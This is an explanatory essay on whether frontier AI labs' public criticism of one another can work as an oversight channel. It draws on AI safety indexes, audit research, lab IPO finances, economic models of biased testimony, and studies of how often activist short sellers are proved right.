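# Can competitors' public attacks on each other work as an oversight channel for AI labs?

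## What would it take for rivals' criticism to count as oversight?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). They compete for customers, staff and investors, and they criticise each other in public. Their executives accuse other labs of weak safety practice, of misleading the public, or of exaggerating the dangers of AI for commercial gain. Outsiders may learn something they need to know from some of these accusations, but others are ordinary salesmanship.

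An oversight channel is a regular route by which information about a company's conduct reaches people who can check it and make the company correct any problems. Examples include financial audits and air crash investigations. A rival's accusation can at most reveal a problem. Someone else must be able to confirm it, and someone must have enough power over the company to force a change. Whether an accusation leads to a correction therefore depends largely on the checks that labs are already subject to.

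### What the labs publish, and who checks it

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's safety work comes from the lab. A lab usually publishes a system card (also called a model card) with each new model, describing the safety tests, their results and the safeguards. A typical card covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do things such as break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Some labs also run human uplift trials, which compare how far people get on a harmful task with and without the model's help. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what the lab will do if it finds them. Incident reports cover problems that have already occurred, such as a security breach or a serious case of misuse.

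Safety practices vary across AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had eight experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators. The panel advised the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to start with the basics, including a published framework and system cards. Even Anthropic, which ranked highest, drew criticism for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of testing.

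Outside checks on AI labs are limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, wrote that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a lab grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues want to build up a profession of AI auditors, so they have an interest in showing that current checks fall short. But the institute's panel, which shares no members with that group, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the labs' external reviewers were not truly independent, and it urged Google DeepMind not to hand-pick and pay its own. Z.ai, a smaller Chinese lab, received one of the better marks on this point for letting outside evaluators publish their results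 uncensored.

Governments have begun to take part in oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some models before release, by agreement with the developers. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. China requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. These rules are new and mostly require companies to document and disclose information, so someone still has to judge whether that information is true.

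The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July, suggests how far the voluntary part of the system has got. It grades nine companies, including the French lab Mistral for the first time. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with xAI falling from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

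The institute says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable so that companies feel pressure on their reputations. A rival that makes a public accusation applies the same kind of pressure. The institute has the advantage of not selling a competing model, but its 2025 panel worked from public documents and a questionnaire that three of the eight companies did not return. The panel could therefore see little that the companies had not chosen to show, and a competitor might see more.

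### What a rival can see, and what it cannot

A rival's staff read a system card differently from a journalist or a regulator, because they run the same tests themselves. The result of a dangerous-capability test depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of the model. A model that fails when given one bare question may succeed when given tools, fifty attempts and some training on the task. A card that reports only the failure looks reassuring to most readers, but an engineer who has spent months on the same kind of test will want to know how many attempts the model got. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, and a competitor's specialists are among the few outsiders who can guess which missing detail matters.

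People also move between labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI years before he started xAI. New hires have some idea of how their old employer behaves when a launch date approaches. But confidentiality agreements limit how much of this they may share, and their knowledge becomes outdated, since someone who left a lab in 2021 has no direct knowledge of how it tested a model in 2026.

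A lab's safety team can also run in-house tests on a competitor's public model on the day of release, with more computing power than most university groups could afford. The labs have done business with each other too. In early 2026, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* described an industry in which rivals were also each other's customers, suppliers and partners, though those relations were hardening into direct competition.

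The limits on a rival's access are at least as important. A rival cannot see another lab's unreleased models, test results omitted from that lab's system card, or how the lab's staff use its models. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, and they would have auditors examine internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. An auditor might get that access under a strict confidentiality agreement, but a competitor is among the last parties a lab would grant it to. So when one lab makes an allegation about another's internal workings, its people have usually either inferred it from public evidence or heard it from someone, and readers can seldom tell which.

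### The money at stake

Several rival AI labs are now publicly traded or belong to companies that are. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on 12 June in a $75 billion offering, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. They closed the first day at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion by then. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) puts the total raised by Anthropic and its selling co-founders at $119.5 billion, including a private placement and the extra shares that the banks sold after trading started. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies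 that have traded publicly for years.

OpenAI has filed for an IPO but has not listed. It disclosed a confidential filing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By the end of September it had announced a delay, according to Rao's *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (2026). At the start of December it planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). It was then still seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from its September target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

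With sums like these, a successful attack is worth a great deal to the attacker. A one per cent fall from Anthropic's first closing price would cut the company's value by about $17.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic court some of the same investors, so doubts about one could send money to the other. But the companies also have a reason to hold back, because their funding is so entangled that Axios judged even the fiercest rivals to depend on each other's survival.

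A stock market listing also changes what outsiders can check. Radar Digital compared OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, about $13.5 billion, with Anthropic's loss of $567 million. It cautioned that OpenAI's figure came from press reporting, while Anthropic's came from its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. But a prospectus covers safety only where it affects the business, and much of what matters about a lab's testing may never appear there.

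### Four kinds of attack

It helps to sort labs' public criticisms of each other by what would settle them, because people who complain about "mud-slinging" tend to group together statements that have little in common. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of attack | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim about conduct | "They released the model before finishing the tests their own framework requires." | Dated test records, or testimony from staff |
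| Claim about a product's behaviour | "Their chatbot drops its safeguards if you write in Welsh." | Running the same test on the same version |
| Claim about motive | "They talk up the dangers so that regulators will shut out smaller companies." | Internal messages, and often not even those |
| General disparagement | "They don't take safety seriously." | Nothing |

A claim is checkable if it is specific enough that an outsider with the right access could show it to be true or false. Checking a claim about a company's conduct usually requires access to its files, but checking one about a product's behaviour may require only an ordinary account, so any competent researcher could do it. Claims about products need to be tested quickly, because the company can change the product at any time, and if it fixes the fault before anyone tests the claim, the accuser will look wrong.

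Claims about motive need particular care because they can be true but irrelevant. A lab may well profit from warning that AI is dangerous, but that does not change how dangerous AI is. An accuser who also says the warning is false is making a separate claim, which needs its own evidence. General disparagement, like the boasting that advertising lawyers call puffery, is too vague to prove or disprove.

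Real statements often mix checkable claims with opinion. In an episode that Axios covered, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "deceptive". He could have meant that they misdescribed OpenAI's plans, which someone could check, or only that he disliked the advertisements. It therefore makes sense to judge each claim separately, since one speech or post may contain several.

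It also matters who is speaking. A company's lawyers have normally reviewed its official statements, and the company has to answer for them. These statements are therefore cautious, so a specific accusation in one is worth noticing. An employee's post on a personal account may draw on real expertise and be blunter, but the employer can quickly disown it. Counting such posts as the lab's position would overstate how much the labs themselves attack each other.

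A leaked internal memo is harder to classify. A lab's leaders write memos for colleagues rather than customers, so a memo may show what they believe about a competitor. But leaders also write memos to rally staff, and an executive whose company often has leaks will expect the text to reach the press. The leaker also chooses when to release the memo and sometimes which parts to include.

### Five tests

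Any accusation by a competitor, in AI or in an older industry, can go through the same five questions.

One test is whether the criticism reveals anything that the accused company, journalists or researchers had not already made public. A rival that repeats a known failing to a larger audience may do some good, but it has not discovered anything.

One test of rivals' criticism is its accuracy. Later evidence may confirm a claim, refute it or leave it unresolved. The count should include unresolved claims, because omitting them would make either the accusers or the accused look better than they should, depending on how those claims would have turned out. An accurate accusation can still mislead, for instance when the accuser does the same thing and doesn't say so.

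For a rival's accusation to count as oversight, someone outside the accused company needs to be able to verify it, which may not be possible even when the accusation is true. The important questions are who could check it, what access they would need, and whether they could finish in time to matter. If the answer comes three years later, through a lawsuit, the lab will usually have already retired the model.

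To count as oversight, criticism would have to lead to correction. The company might finish a test, publish a missing document or withdraw a product, or a regulator might step in. A sharp reply on social media is not a correction. Timing can also be misleading, because a company that changes course after an attack may have planned the change months before, or may have been responding to its customers.

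To count as oversight, rivals' accusations would need to cover the most serious dangers, though this test applies more to the accusations as a whole than to any one of them. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security such as the theft of a model, and wider social effects such as addiction. The institute's 2025 panel gave no company better than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable systems. If rivals argued mainly about advertising and chatbot manners, their criticism could be entirely accurate but would leave out the most serious problems.

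Criticism that passes some of these tests tends to fail others. Suppose a lab complains that a competitor released a model without a system card. Anyone can confirm this quickly, and the competitor can fix it by publishing the card. But anyone could also have noticed the problem without the lab's complaint, and a missing card doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Now suppose the lab alleges that the competitor's engineers have spent months using an unreleased model to write code, with nobody monitoring what the model does. If true, this would be new and serious, but the accuser is unlikely to know it first-hand, and the public couldn't confirm it. For rivals' criticism to work as oversight, either a fair share of it has to fall between these two cases, or someone with access inside the lab has to investigate the accusations that outsiders can't check.

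## When should an accusation be believed if the accuser profits from it?

Often nobody can check a lab's claim about a rival in time to matter, so readers have to judge it by what they know of the accuser, which gains if they believe it. Economists have studied this kind of testimony since the early 1980s. In their models, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver has to make a decision that affects the sender. Here the sender is the accusing lab, and the receiver may be a customer, an investor or a regulator.

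*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In models of cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can stay silent but can't lie. Labs' accusations fall between the two, since a false one may lead to a lawsuit or may have no consequences for the accuser.

### When talk costs nothing

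In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a receiver can learn from cheap talk when the two sides want somewhat different things. They found that the sender reports only a broad category, never exactly what it knows, and that the categories become finer as the two sides' interests move closer together.

Suppose a number from 0 to 100 measures how dangerous a lab's new model is, with every value equally likely beforehand. Regulators want the strength of their response to match the number, and they mind errors in either direction equally. A rival knows the number but wants the response to be 10 points too strong. If regulators took the rival's figures at face value, the rival would add 10 to each. Regulators would learn to subtract 10, the rival would start adding 20, and the exact figures would soon be useless.

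A cruder message can still be credible. The rival says "low" when the number is below 30 and "high" when it is above. Regulators respond with the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If the true number is 20, the rival would like a response of 30, and since 15 is nearer to 30 than 65 is, it has no reason to exaggerate. At exactly 30 it would like 40, which is equally far from both responses, so the line between "low" and "high" has to fall there. If the bias were 5 points instead of 10, the rival could credibly use three categories. At 25 points or more, regulators should ignore what it says.

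A competitor's bias may be worse than any fixed number of points. If a lab gains from every extra bit of alarm about a rival, whatever the truth, it will always send the most damaging message it can, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who always want to push the receiver's belief in the same direction, and note that cheap talk has no influence on the outcome. General disparagement ("they don't take safety seriously") and most claims about motive come close to this case.

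By the same reasoning, statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. A lab that calls a competitor's testing better than its own loses something by saying so, so readers have some reason to think it is sincere. But an occasional compliment may also be an easy way for a lab to make its next attack more believable.

### When a firm could prove its case

Receivers do much better when the sender has evidence that it can show or hide but not falsify. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold data or be vague, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom showed that the buyer should be extremely suspicious and assume that whatever the salesman withholds is bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything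 relevant.

The argument works by unravelling. Suppose labs score from 1 to 5 on a safety test, each score is equally common, and each lab knows only its own score. If every lab kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 3, so labs with a 4 or 5 would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a score of about 2, so labs with a 3 would publish, followed by those with a 2. Only labs with a 1 would stay silent, and readers could infer their score from that. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* makes essentially the same argument about warranties. If a maker of reliable goods can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns, buyers will suspect a maker who refuses to.

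When a lab says that a rival released a model before finishing its tests, readers don't have to trust the accuser. They can ask whether the rival has dated test records that it could easily publish. If the rival has such records but doesn't publish them, that is evidence against it. A self-interested accuser can therefore be useful by raising a question that the accused could easily answer.

Milgrom said explicitly that the result depends on a strong assumption. The buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so that she can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a frontier lab is hiding something. A system card lists the tests the lab chose to report, and a missing test may have gone badly or may never have been run.

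Silence reveals much less when the silent party might have nothing to disclose. Kartik and colleagues build this possibility into their model, following earlier work by the economist Ronald Dye. In a simple version, readers think there is a 50% chance that a lab has run a certain test, and scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. A lab that scores above about 41 will publish its result. A lab that scores lower will stay quiet, because readers who see no result can't tell whether it ran the test and will put its expected score at about 41. If readers are 90% sure that the lab ran the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. Rules requiring labs to run particular tests would therefore make silence more informative, even if labs didn't have to publish the results.

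Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only a few data points. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Most readers of a long system card are in this position. A competitor's specialists can help by pointing to a result the lab left out of its summary, though they will choose the one that looks worst for the lab.

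Companies also sometimes stay silent for innocent reasons. Kartik and colleagues mention drinks companies that keep their ingredients secret because a list would give away the recipe. A lab may have a better reason, since the details of a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons could themselves be dangerous. An inspector under a confidentiality agreement could still see those details, but the public can't conclude much from their absence.

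### Rivals as opposing advocates

Courts rely on two biased parties to inform a judge, and rival labs might inform the public in the same way. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that, when information is verifiable, such competition can be either unnecessary or insufficient. A decision maker who understands the issue and the parties' motives may learn everything from one interested party by assuming that whatever the party withholds is unfavorable to it. One who is poorly informed or easily led may not learn everything even from several competing parties. Competition helps most when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because the decision maker then needs less knowledge and sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known and will therefore provide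 the proof.

For this to work between labs, the lab that wants the truth known must also know it. Rivals often know how a lab's public products behave. They seldom know about its internal conduct, such as whether it skipped a test, and the accused lab, which does know, has no wish to say so.

Labs' interests are also opposed less often than their public quarrels suggest. Labs compete over which of them is safer, but they may all prefer that customers and legislators not think about a weakness they share. If every lab's method for detecting deception in its models is unreliable, a lab that attacks a rival's method invites questions about its own. None of them then wants the problem known, and adding more labs with the same weakness doesn't change that.

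Milgrom and Roberts also assume that the parties can't lie. More recent work assumes that they can, but are penalized for it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) considers two equally informed senders with conflicting interests, who face larger penalties for larger distortions. The receiver can count on making the right choice when the penalties are high enough to deter both senders from misreporting. Otherwise, either sender may distort the truth, and hearing from both doesn't guarantee that the receiver learns it.

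Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, asked when a second source is worth having. A single biased source exaggerates mostly in close cases, where a small distortion with fairly minor consequences for the source is enough to change the receiver's decision. An opposing source can expose this, but it may add distortions of its own. They found that the receiver gains when the added source faces sufficiently serious consequences for misreporting, because its own distortions then stop causing mistakes while its presence still restrains the first source. They concluded that "plurality and accountability are complements".

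The result depends on how the paper chooses among the many outcomes its model allows. It compares competition with the least informative outcome under a single source, and it acknowledges that a very sceptical receiver could learn almost everything from that source alone. Still, it is fairly clear that having more AI labs criticise each other will reliably improve public information only if they are penalised for getting things wrong.

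Their extension to more than two sources is more encouraging. If at least three sources know the facts and a lone dissenter can't overturn what the others agree on, all of them can have reason to report honestly. Several labs testing the same public chatbot might come close to meeting these conditions, but they would not on a question about one lab's internal records.

Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosing evidence is expensive, adding senders makes each one disclose less. Suppose a lab's evidence is barely worth the legal fees of publishing it. The lab believes the evidence is true, so it expects anything other informed parties reveal to move regulators in the same direction, on average. The more it expects them to reveal, the less it gains by paying to publish. This happens even when the other parties are its opponents, so it differs from ordinary free-riding, in which people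 leave a shared task to each other. In some cases regulators end up knowing less than they would have with a single sender.

When hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it, the effect reverses, and each sender's disclosure encourages the others to disclose. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. California's SB 53 similarly penalizes labs for concealing their own serious incidents, but a lab that notices a problem at a competitor is generally free to say nothing.

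The discussion so far assumes that senders already have evidence, but someone has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator. In their model, a decision maker wants evidence for and against a proposal, but can tie payment only to her eventual decision. She struggles to reward a neutral investigator for thorough work without also rewarding idleness, because strong evidence on both sides leaves her undecided, just as no evidence would. If she instead hires one advocate for each side and pays each when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends the argument to contracts that reward the information itself and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

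Labs have a motive to search for evidence against their rivals, but they can't search a rival's files, while the advocates in the model can look for evidence on their side of the case. The advocates also win only by persuading a decision maker with evidence they can't forge. A lab can win as soon as a customer switches or an investor hesitates, even if its evidence would not have survived a hearing. So the argument for advocates supports rivals' criticism most strongly where someone like a judge must assess an accusation before the accuser can benefit from it.

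### Accusers with a reputation to keep

If an accuser expects to speak again, it has to consider that a false claim may make people less likely to believe it later. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, examined how far this protects investors from people who make announcements about shares and then trade on the effect. They concluded that an opportunist can move prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", because inside information is imprecise. Even honest people are sometimes wrong, so a false announcement doesn't prove dishonesty.

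Reputation can be slow to expose an opportunist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Investors think an accuser is 80% likely to be honest. An honest accuser's claims prove right 90% of the time, and an opportunist's 60%. One wrong claim lowers the investors' belief that the accuser is honest to 50%. Four correct claims in a row bring it back above 80%, and an opportunist could then risk another lie. If honest accusers never made mistakes, the first false claim would have exposed the opportunist.

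In *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, Brendel and Ryans (2021) apply this model to investors who bet on a share price falling and then publish an attack on the company. They expect these investors to be truthful most of the time, because a good track record makes the market react more strongly to the next report. They also expect some reports to be deliberately false, because lying occasionally is more profitable than never lying. Researchers have separately measured how often short sellers prove right in practice.

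The reputation model suits labs less well than short sellers. It requires the truth to come out often enough for the audience to learn whose accusations are reliable. An overvalued company may eventually collapse, but the public may never learn whether a lab skipped a test in the week before a launch. Short sellers also depend on the credibility of their reports for their income, whereas labs make money from their models, and customers are unlikely to leave a good chatbot because its maker was wrong about a competitor. A lab about to hold a large share sale might also reasonably decide that damaging a rival now is worth some loss of trust later.

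The law can penalise false accusations even if nobody tracks the accuser's record. Brendel and Ryans note that a short seller who publishes false statements risks liability for securities fraud and can face a defamation suit. To win a US defamation case, the target must show that the short seller told someone else a falsehood presented as fact, was negligent or malicious in doing so, and caused damage. Short sellers have escaped liability by showing that their statements were accurate or were only opinion. The opinion defence gives accusers a reason to make vague claims, which carry little risk whether or not they are true. Targets can also sue over an accurate report in the hope that its author will withdraw it to save legal fees, so the threat of a lawsuit can discourage true accusations as well.

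### How far an accusation should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows what these incentives do to the value of an accusation. It is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, and for this purpose it needs three numbers. One is the prior, the probability that the lab is guilty before anyone speaks. The others are how often a rival would accuse a guilty lab and how often it would accuse an innocent one:

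chance of guilt after an accusation = (prior × accusation rate if guilty) ÷ (overall accusation rate)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs skip a promised safety test in 20% of launches. Out of 1,000 launches, 200 are guilty cases and 800 are innocent. A rival that faces no penalty for being wrong accuses in 90% of the guilty cases and 60% of the innocent ones. It makes 180 true accusations and 480 false ones, so about 27% of its accusations are true. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a lab had skipped the test should raise that estimate only slightly after hearing the rival's accusation.

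If penalties cut false accusations to 10% of innocent cases, there are only 80 false accusations alongside the 180 true ones. An accusation then raises the probability of guilt to about 69%, even though the rival knows no more than before and dislikes its competitor just as much.

But the penalties, or other reasons for caution, may also deter accusers who are right. If rivals accuse in only 20% of guilty cases, they make 40 true accusations and still make 80 false ones. The probability of guilt after an accusation then falls back to about 33%. If rivals stay silent, it is about 18%, almost where it started.

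| What rivals do | Accuse if guilty | Accuse if innocent | Chance of guilt after an accusation | Chance of guilt after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack freely | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Avoid most false attacks | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Also hold back true ones | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| Hold back, but are rarely wrong | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |

In the last row of the table, rivals are just as reluctant to accuse a guilty lab as in the row above, but they accuse only 2% of innocent ones. An accusation is again worth about as much as it was under penalties without restraint, because its worth depends on the rate of false accusations compared with the rate of true ones. Silence, however, stays close to worthless in both of the last two rows, because rivals keep quiet in four out of five guilty cases. It is far more reassuring in the first two rows, where rivals accuse nine in ten guilty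 labs, especially when they also avoid most false attacks. A lab that escapes criticism from a competitor that attacks freely has therefore earned some trust, even though that competitor's attacks deserve little belief.

The starting probability matters too. If only 5% of labs skipped the test, an accusation from a rival that avoids most false attacks would raise the probability to about 32% instead of 69%. Believing an unlikely charge therefore requires a more reliable accuser or evidence that doesn't depend on the accuser.

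A second accuser helps only if it has its own information. When two rivals that attack freely accuse the same lab independently, the probability that the accusation is true rises to about 36%. It would rise to about 95% if both rivals avoided most false attacks. An accusation that merely repeats another adds no evidence, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether two executives have separate sources or have read the same rumour.

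An inspector could use accusations to decide where to look first, even without believing them. Suppose she had time to check 100 of the 1,000 launches. If she chose them at random, she would expect to find 20 skipped tests. If she chose from the launches accused by rivals who attacked freely, she would find about 27, and penalties for false attacks would raise that to about 69. If rivals also held back true accusations, she would have only 120 accused launches to choose from, and 160 of the 200 skipped tests would be among the launches no rival had accused.

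## How often are short sellers right?

Activist short sellers are useful for studying self-interested accusers because they publish dated accusations against named companies and make money if other investors believe them. Later share prices, lawsuits and bankruptcies give some indication of whether the accusations had merit.

### How a bet against a share pays

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows 1,000 shares trading at $50 and sells them for $50,000. If the price falls to $40, she can buy them back for $40,000 and keep the $10,000 difference, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $80, she has to pay $80,000 and loses $30,000. She can't make more than $50,000, because a share's price can't fall below zero, but her potential losses have no limit.

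Most short sellers then wait quietly for the price to fall. An activist short seller publishes research to try to make it fall. According to *Activist Short Sellers Are The Dark Knights Of Wall Street*, an article from Labaton, a law firm that represents shareholders, this research can include interviewing former employees, studying the company's products and watching its premises. Suppose an activist spends $100,000 on research, sells $5 million of borrowed shares and publishes a report. If the price falls 7%, he makes $350,000, or $250,000 after paying for the research. If investors ignore the report and the price rises 7%, he loses $450,000, including the cost of the research.

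*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) covers 323 public campaigns that 53 hedge funds (private investment funds for wealthy and institutional clients) ran between 1996 and 2019. From 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the targets' share prices fell by an average of 7% relative to what movements in the wider market would predict. By day 100 the loss had grown to about 10%. The lack of a recovery suggests that the campaigns did more than frighten investors.

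### What counts as being right

Appel and Fos also checked whether later events bore out the allegations, without considering the share price. They excluded campaigns that only called a company overvalued. About 34% of the rest succeeded by their definition.

Some of these decisions took judgement. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman called Herbalife, which sells nutrition products through a network of distributors, a "pyramid scheme". The company later agreed to pay $200 million over charges that it had misled consumers, but the US Federal Trade Commission did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted the campaign as a success, though they acknowledged that events had not fully confirmed the allegations. Their successes also include a 2013 warning that the chip company EZchip was vulnerable to competitors. The warning didn't expose any wrongdoing, but they counted it because it proved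 right six months later, when Cisco announced a competing processor.

Fraud allegations are a closer match for what AI overseers need. BSIC's *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article from a student investment club, reports the often-quoted figure that investigations or events confirmed only 30% of 159 fraud allegations. The figure probably comes from a 2019 study by the accounting researcher Antonis Kartapanis, since Appel and Fos attribute a confirmation rate of about 30% to him. His sample was broader than Appel and Fos's, including individuals and small research firms as well as funds.

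On these numbers, about 48 allegations were confirmed and 111 were not. Many of the 111 may have been false, but the lack of confirmation doesn't prove it, because an allegation can be confirmed only if someone with the power to look inside the company decides to do so. Brendel and Ryans point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, weighs the likely penalties against the cost of an investigation before opening one. A company that investigates itself usually hires outside lawyers, and legal privilege then lets it keep their findings secret. Lawsuits may not settle the matter either. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds that had led to shareholder lawsuits. None of the cases reached a verdict, and the companies that settled almost never admitted wrongdoing.

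A confirmation rate of 30% may also be high, depending on how common fraud is among similar companies that nobody accused. If, hypothetically, 3% of those companies had committed a provable fraud, the accused companies would be ten times as likely to have committed one, and an inspector could use the accusations to decide where to look first.

The accusers made money from many of the unconfirmed claims too. In the weeks around the announcement, the target's shares fell by an average of 10.8% in the campaigns that Appel and Fos counted as successes and 6.9% in the others. After 200 trading days, the gap between the two groups had widened to about 25 percentage points. Appel and Fos caution that sorting campaigns by how they ended can bias the comparison. Still, it suggests that activists have a much stronger financial reason to be right if they keep the bet open for most of a year than if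 they close it within weeks.

### Telling strong reports from weak ones

Readers can give more weight to some short reports than to others. Appel and Fos called an allegation verifiable if proof of it could already exist when the fund made it, for instance in the company's books. This is close to a checkable claim. Verifiable allegations made up 23% of the campaigns in that part of the study and were about two-thirds more likely to succeed than the rest. With an overall success rate of 34%, that implies roughly half of the verifiable allegations succeeded, compared with three in ten of the others. But share prices didn't clearly fall further when an allegation was verifiable, so investors may have been missing a useful clue.

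New evidence also matters. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 US campaigns between 2006 and 2011 by investors who were too small to move a share price with their own money and had to persuade existing shareholders to sell. When these investors published their reports, many more people looked up the target's official filings, which suggests that at least some readers checked the claims. Brendel and Ryans cite the same research as evidence that reports with new information are associated with falls in the share price.

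The amount of money bet on an accusation is another clue to whether it is right. *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas, summarises their 2024 study of campaigns that alleged fraud. A year after the accusations became public, the targets that investors had heavily shorted beforehand had done 25 percentage points worse than the lightly shorted ones, after allowing for the accuser's track record. They were also more likely to change auditors, correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and lose their stock exchange listing.

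The link between the size of the bets and later returns was stronger when shorting was expensive or risky. That makes sense if people need better evidence before they pay more to back a claim. Some of the bets may have come from other investors who had spotted the same trouble, so their size doesn't reflect only the activist's confidence. Still, readers of a rival lab's accusation don't have even this clue, because the lab can make a weak accusation as easily as a strong one.

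The accused company's response can also be informative, though silence is often less informative than it seems. Brendel and Ryans collected 351 activist reports from 1996 to 2018 and found that companies responded to only 31% of them. Companies issued a public denial after 28% of reports, gave investors additional information after 12%, sued or threatened to sue after 6%, and had outside lawyers investigate after 4%. Some did more than one of these.

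Companies that stayed silent had fewer bad outcomes than those that responded, the opposite of what we would expect if silence were a confession, as the unravelling argument implies. This is probably because many reports were too weak to need an answer. Companies responded to 52% of the reports accompanied by the steepest price falls and to 24% of the others. Responding costs money, exposes the company to liability if the response contains errors, and may bring the accuser more attention. So if a lab ignores a rival's post that few people took seriously, its silence is barely evidence that the accusation is true.

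Companies that launched internal investigations were significantly more likely to lose their stock exchange listing or face SEC enforcement over their accounts, and less likely to find a buyer. The investigations probably didn't cause these outcomes. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most listed US firms are, must investigate when they see clear signs of fraud or crime, so the companies that investigated tended to be those facing serious allegations. The group is also small, at about 14 of the 351 reports (4%).

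### Who finds corporate fraud

An accuser can be right fairly often and still find only a small part of the wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 cases between 1996 and 2004 in which shareholders sued a US company with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to learn who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

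Short sellers were harder to count because they have no reason to name themselves as the source of a story, so Dyck and colleagues looked for unusually large short positions before each fraud emerged. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) breaks down the results and credits short sellers with detecting 15% of the cases, though the totals in the summary of Dyck and colleagues' paper imply about 11%.

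In the same breakdown, clients and competitors together account for 5%, or about 11 cases. That is low, given that competitors know their industry well and would gain from a rival's disgrace. The count may understate competitors' role, because they could have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit. It also leaves out any fraud that never came to light. Even so, it gives little reason to expect rivals to be a main source of information about hidden misconduct.

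Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to access. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, whereas short sellers must search for it from outside. In their analysis, access to inside information raised an actor's chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest cases, which suggests that outsiders are willing to search when enough is at stake.

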